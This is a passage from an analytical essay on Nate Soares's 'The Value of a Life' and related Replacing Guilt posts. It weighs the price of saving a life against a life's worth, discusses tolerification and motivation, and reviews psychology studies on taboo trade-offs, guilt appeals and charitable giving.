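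Rothfeld could be right in principle. If art matters for its own sake, m includes the good that art does, and some spending on art might do more good than the same amount spent on nets. But $5,000 buys 250 theatre tickets at $20 each, and few people would say 250 evenings at the theatre matter as much as a child's life. A library that thousands of people will use for decades is a better candidate. One commenter on Chappell's post suggested asking the people whom donors mean to help whether they would prefer more soup or more Proust.

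This means a donor may have aims besides saving the most lives, as Soares accepts, but it doesn't change how a donor can save the most lives.

### The gap as a measure

Soares calls the gap between price and worth "a direct measure of how bad things are". Taken literally, this can't be right. Suppose ten people will die this year unless somebody spends $3,000 on each of them. Now suppose a million people are in the same position. The price of saving a life is the same in both cases, and so is the gap, but the second is far worse.

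The gap can also grow while the world gets better. If researchers invent a vaccine that saves lives for $100 each, the price of saving a life falls from $3,000 to $100 and the gap widens. A disease that no amount of money can cure adds nothing to the gap, however many people it kills.

Soares doesn't discuss these cases, but his story contains one. The picks and shovels that cut the yearly deaths from a hundred to two also lower the price of saving a life. That widens the gap between the price and what a life is worth, so by this measure the village is worse off than before, even though it now loses far fewer people.

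The price applies only to the next life that somebody could save. To measure how much is going wrong, one would have to add up V − p × m for every worthwhile rescue that nobody carries out. A million people who could be saved for $3,000 each would then count for 100,000 times as much as ten such people. The total would also have to include the deaths that no amount of money can yet prevent.

A weaker version of Soares's claim is more plausible. If people spent their money impartially, they would already have taken every chance to save a life for a few thousand dollars, and saving the next life would cost more. The low price shows that some people are dying for lack of sums that others would hardly miss, though it doesn't show how many.

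Soares also seems to have meant something broader, because on the blog he links the gap to being trapped on "ancient Earth" before people have learned to harness the stars. On this reading, the gap is between how little people can do for each other now and how much they would do if they had the means. Donors can narrow it only by raising the price of saving a life, which happens as they fund the cheapest rescues and more expensive ones remain.

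## How the essay is meant to motivate and how readers took it

Soares wants readers to do something about the gap between price and worth, but he thinks most people look away from it. He explains how they do this in "See the dark world", a later post in *Replacing Guilt*, where he returns to Alice and Bob and gives a new explanation of what is wrong with them.

### Tolerification

"Tolerification" is Soares's word for the reflex of explaining a bad fact so that it seems tolerable. His simplest example is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Another is Dave, who fails a job interview and tells his friends the interviewers were biased and asked stupid questions. Carol agrees that it is terrible for children to suffer abroad, but only after convincing herself that she does her part by helping her own community. Each has found a reason not to feel pressure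 from what is wrong with the world, without concluding that the world is good.

Alice and Bob are uncomfortable after learning that saving a life costs only a few thousand dollars. Bob says lives are sacred and refuses to put a number on them, which leaves him with no discrepancy to explain and no responsibility to take on. Alice accepts the number, gives up the belief that lives are sacred, and decides that a life is worth little more than a few thousand cans of Coke, so she can worry less about saving people. Soares treated these responses as mistakes in reasoning in the dragon story, but here he treats them as ways of finding relief.

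The new diagnosis doesn't fit the village very well. Everyone there is already working to save everyone else, so Alice has little to gain from valuing a life less. It fits people in rich countries better, because they could save someone and mostly don't.

The diagnosis also doesn't show that Alice or Bob is wrong, since people can want a belief to be true and still have good reasons for it. Dave's interviewers may have been biased. Someone who won't press the button because it might kill a stranger may be following a principle they would keep even if it required a great personal sacrifice. Soares still needs his arguments about price and worth to answer Alice and Bob, because the diagnosis only suggests why some people resist those arguments.

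### Asking "what if?"

Soares's remedy is for readers to ask what they would do if lives were nearly invaluable and saving one cost only a few thousand dollars. They can answer without believing this is true, and he thinks that having a plan makes it easier to admit that the world really is that way. Similarly, Dave could ask what he would do if he had failed the interview because he lacked the skills. He might practise more or change careers. If he needed a job soon, he might apply to many places, knowing that most would turn him down.

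Soares asks similar questions about harder subjects. What if an unwanted pregnancy can ruin the lives of both mother and child, and unborn children also have a right to life? What if people are dying of poverty and you need a new car to keep your job, but could spare a few thousand dollars if you had to? He neither claims that these descriptions are accurate nor answers the questions. He even allows that someone might decide to move to a cabin in the woods and try to forget about it all.

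Soares claims that people who stop explaining the world away can find resolve. His evidence is his own experience. He writes that this "tolerification" is toxic to motivation "in me", and that he finds a deep well of drive when he faces how bad things are. He also mentions seeing at least a dozen failed relationships drag on for months because people wouldn't face the truth. That suggests denial can do harm, but not that facing the truth gives people energy.

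### The closing appeal

At the end of *The value of a life*, Soares addresses readers who now want to close the gap between the price of saving a life and what a life is worth. A few might go to work for an effective cause, but most would help by giving money wherever lives are cheapest to save. He would rather they join the effort "filled with hot fury or cold resolve" than out of guilt or shame. The phrase comes from his story, in which the villagers turn their hot fury into cold resolve when the dragon raises the tax.

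Soares doesn't ask readers for much. He says they should care for themselves before others, as the villagers in his story learned to do in their third year. They don't need to become destitute, and he considers even a small amount of money or effort well spent. He says that pledging 10% of one's earnings is difficult and deserves "great acclaim".

Such mild terms are hard to derive from the rest of the essay. The villagers rest and go to the cinema only when doing so saves more lives than mining would. Someone who earns $60,000 and gives away 10% donates $6,000 a year, enough to save at least one person at GiveWell's current estimates. By the villagers' rule, that donor could keep the next $6,000 only if spending it on themselves would eventually save more people than donating it, which few donors could show.

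Soares avoids this conclusion by not treating giving as a duty. Elsewhere in *Replacing Guilt* he asks readers to drop their sense of obligation and see what they still want to fight for. The gap then gives them a reason to donate, and they decide how far to act on it. His position is consistent, but the essay doesn't argue against the view that rich people owe more than 10%.

### Acting without the feeling

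Soares also writes in his closing appeal that caring means doing the right thing even without overwhelming emotion, just as courage means doing it despite fear. He makes the same comparison in "On Caring", where he describes an internal "care-o-meter" that works for about 150 people but can't register billions. He suggests that saving the whole world would feel about as good as saving one person.

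Soares's example is Daniel, a student who decides that washing the oil off a seabird is worth three minutes of his time, or $3. The BP oil spill has coated thousands of birds. Daniel knows that his feelings won't grow with the number of birds, so he multiplies instead, and finds that saving them is worth two months' hard work or $50,000 to him. Then he thinks about hunger and disease and realises that he can't spend even $3 on a bird, because people need the money more. He still believes that a bird's survival matters more than some things that sell for $3.

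Daniel's own budget has shown him that the price of saving a life differs from what the life is worth. Unlike Alice, he doesn't conclude that a bird is worth less than $3 just because he can't afford to save it.

"On Caring" tells people to act without waiting for a feeling that will never be strong enough, whereas "See the dark world" tells them to look at the world until they feel something. Soares reconciles the two in "Detach the grim-o-meter". He writes that a person's grimness has about seven settings, or at most twelve, so it can't track the state of a world with billions of people. He advises letting grimness rise when the work at hand gets harder and fall when there is time to rest, which means someone can look at terrible things, feel resolve, and then go on a picnic.

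"Choose without suffering" is about people who get frustrated because all their options seem unacceptable. Soares tells them to look for another option first and then to ask for help. If neither works, they should compare the options with each other rather than with how things ought to be. A million people may die of preventable diseases whatever a donor does, but the best choice is still the one that saves the most. He wants readers to treat the button the same way, pressing it without much worry while remembering that having to press it is a tragedy.

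In "Dark, not colorless", Soares adds that an empty universe wouldn't make anyone despair, so despair is a sign that something is worth saving. This may help people who have started to feel that nothing matters, but it helps less with the fear that nobody will manage to save a world worth saving.

### Outrage at putting a price on life

Bob's indignation is common, and psychologists have studied it. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues define a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that people mustn't even compare it with ordinary goods. They call exchanging such a value for money a taboo trade-off.

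For their first experiment they recruited 127 students, mostly from campus political groups. The students judged five routine transactions, such as buying a house or paying a doctor, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes, human organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, their outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine transactions and 4.48 for the taboo ones. Only 12 of the students were libertarians, and they expressed little outrage at either kind.

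In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on other needs, such as better equipment and salaries that would attract talented doctors. In another, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver, which the researchers call a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. They also varied what he chose and how long he took to decide.

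Outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert spent the million on the hospital's other needs and 2.45 when he spent it on saving Johnny. When he had to choose between two boys, outrage averaged about 3.8 whichever one he saved. People were also more outraged if he found the choice between Johnny and the money difficult (4.48) than if he found it easy (3.23). When he was choosing between two boys, this pattern reversed, and people thought better of him for taking his time.

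These readers reacted to Robert much as Bob reacts to Alice. In Soares's terms, they had forgotten the dragon. The story didn't mention the other patients whom better equipment and doctors would presumably have saved.

The experiments give less support to Soares's idea that declaring life sacred relieves pressure. People who read about the choice between Johnny and the money were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than people who read about the two boys (4.88 versus 4.06 on a seven-point scale). They were most willing when Robert had agonised over the money. In the first experiment, mainstream liberals and conservatives were also more willing to campaign against the sale of adoption rights after thinking about taboo trade-offs than before.

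Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing. The participants only had to say they would volunteer, and the story may simply have reminded them that hospitals are short of resources. Even so, these results suggest that Bob's outrage could make him want to do more. His mistake may be to put that effort into defending a principle when he could save more people elsewhere.

Bob may not feel much relief either. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, suggest that holding a value sacred can make a decision easier, because people refuse to weigh it against other things. But in their two experiments, the difficulty of a decision and the negative emotion it caused followed different patterns, so a refusal can be easy and still feel unpleasant.

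There is less evidence about Alice. The libertarians didn't mind people selling organs, but Tetlock and colleagues attributed this to the libertarians' belief in free choice, which is compatible with thinking that lives matter a great deal.

Soares's dragon story may be a good way to persuade people like Bob. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, points out that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. The story does this by putting lives on both sides, so that spending too much to save one life means losing others. But a hospital manager who wanted to waste the $1 million could describe the choice in the same way, so a trade-off isn't right just because this description leads people to accept it.

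### Guilt, obligation and giving

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies with 7,512 participants and found that messages meant to induce guilt had a small persuasive effect, about 0.19 standard deviations on average and 0.16 on behaviour. The effect was 0.08 for messages that blamed the audience for someone's suffering and 0.36 for those that just described the suffering. It seemed to disappear after a week, although only one study measured it that late.

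This fits Soares's advice, but most of the studies were about education or the environment, not charity. They also tested guilt that a researcher had just induced, whereas he is writing for people who have long used guilt to motivate themselves.

In *Demanding the Morally Demanding*, Grodeck and Schoenegger (2022) paid 2,500 people £1 each and let them donate any part of it to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Some participants first read an argument about global poverty and how easily people in rich countries can help, while a control group read about parliamentary procedure. The argument raised the share of people who gave by 11 percentage points and the total donated by about 52%.

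Other participants read the same argument and were then told, in one added sentence, that they could do a lot of good by giving, that they should give, or that they were morally obliged to give. None of these additions made a clear difference to how many people gave or how much they gave overall. In a second experiment with 1,200 people, the argument worked about as well as before, and adding the sentence about obligation again changed little. An appeal to opportunity therefore worked no better than an appeal to duty, although one extra sentence and £1 are a weak test.

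The two researchers also asked participants how likely they were ever to pledge a share of their income to charity. People were more open to pledging 1% than 10%. When the pledge was 1%, 34 of 601 people followed a link to learn more, compared with 21 of 593 when it was 10%. That difference in clicks could be due to chance. If it is real, Soares is right that welcoming small amounts attracts more people, but the larger pledge could still raise more money, because it lowered the click rate by only about a third and each person who takes it gives ten times as much of their income.

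In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) gave people a version of Singer's drowning-child argument, along with an evolutionary explanation of why people favour victims who are close by. This appeal raised donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an appeal with a photograph of one child in need. The result is encouraging for Soares's essay, which tries to motivate people by correcting a mistake.

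Soares's main claim is about what keeps a person motivated for years, which these experiments can't test. He is fairly open about how little evidence he has, adding "for me, at least" when he writes that drive from within is more robust than guilt.

### Can facing the dark world do harm?

One objection is that some readers may be better off not dwelling on an intolerable world. It came up in response to *The 8 Techniques to Tolerify the Dark World*, a satirical post that recommends sarcasm, busyness, constant tiredness and, lastly, writing against tolerification as ways to avoid seeing how bad things are. A commenter replied that these are coping mechanisms, and that the post would probably do more harm than good by making people feel bad about them without helping them do anything else. The writer took the criticism well, explained that the post had been an outlet for frustration with their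 own coping, and wondered whether its value had been in writing it rather than in others reading it.

Soares anticipates part of this problem. In a content note partway through "See the dark world", he tells readers to skip the rest if acknowledging adversity in their lives is currently liable to harm them. The warning is sensible, but it relies on readers to judge their own resilience, and those who most need the warning may judge badly. "The Value of a Life" has no such note.

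Soares also argues that acknowledging an unacceptable world won't kill anyone, because the world is already as bad as it is. This doesn't follow, because people can live through something terrible without thinking about it, and thinking about it later can harm them further.

One reader of "On Caring" wrote that some altruists lose heart when they hear about catastrophes to prevent, and work hardest for a vision of how good things could become. The reader pictured the world's problems as dark areas that people gradually light up. Soares could accept this, since he recommends his method to people who want the kind of drive he has, but it means that facing the gap between the price of saving a life and what a life is worth is only one way to become motivated.

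### What readers made of it

The essay has drawn little direct discussion. The Forum version received about ten comments, and the longest exchange was about the source of Soares's figure for rich countries. One reader, who was writing quick reviews of old posts, thought it cleared up a reasonable-seeming objection to effective altruism and found it "emotionally motivating". Another said it had helped to get these things clear. When Soares wrote that he didn't want to turn the essay into a sermon, a third reader answered "Too late!" and called it a great post. These friendly comments came from people already in the movement, so they don't show whether the essay persuades the outsiders he was mainly writing for.

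Readers have taken up the idea of tolerification more than the dragon. *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post*, by a forum user called Akash, gives a few sentences to each post, including "See the dark world", but leaves out "The Value of a Life", probably because Soares lists it only as related reading. Akash illustrates tolerification with poverty and a failed relationship and doesn't mention Alice, Bob or the price of a life. In *An unofficial Replacing Guilt tier list*, Akash quotes "See the dark world" in the top tier. Some of Akash's examples come from AI alignment research, so at least one reader has applied the series, though not this essay, to that work.

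In *We are in triage every second of every day*, Elmore (2016) draws a similar lesson without using a story about a dragon. Elmore compares ordinary life to an emergency in which medics have to decide whom to treat first. Elmore argues that people make such choices all the time, because how they use their resources affects whether others live, and that it is irresponsible to pretend otherwise.

The comparison to triage illustrates Soares's point that deciding whom to save is separate from judging what a person's life is worth. Nobody supposes that a medic who passes over one patient to save two others thinks the first patient's life is worth little. Elmore's tone differs from Soares's, though, because calling someone irresponsible implies that they have failed in a duty, and Soares would rather people helped because they wanted to.
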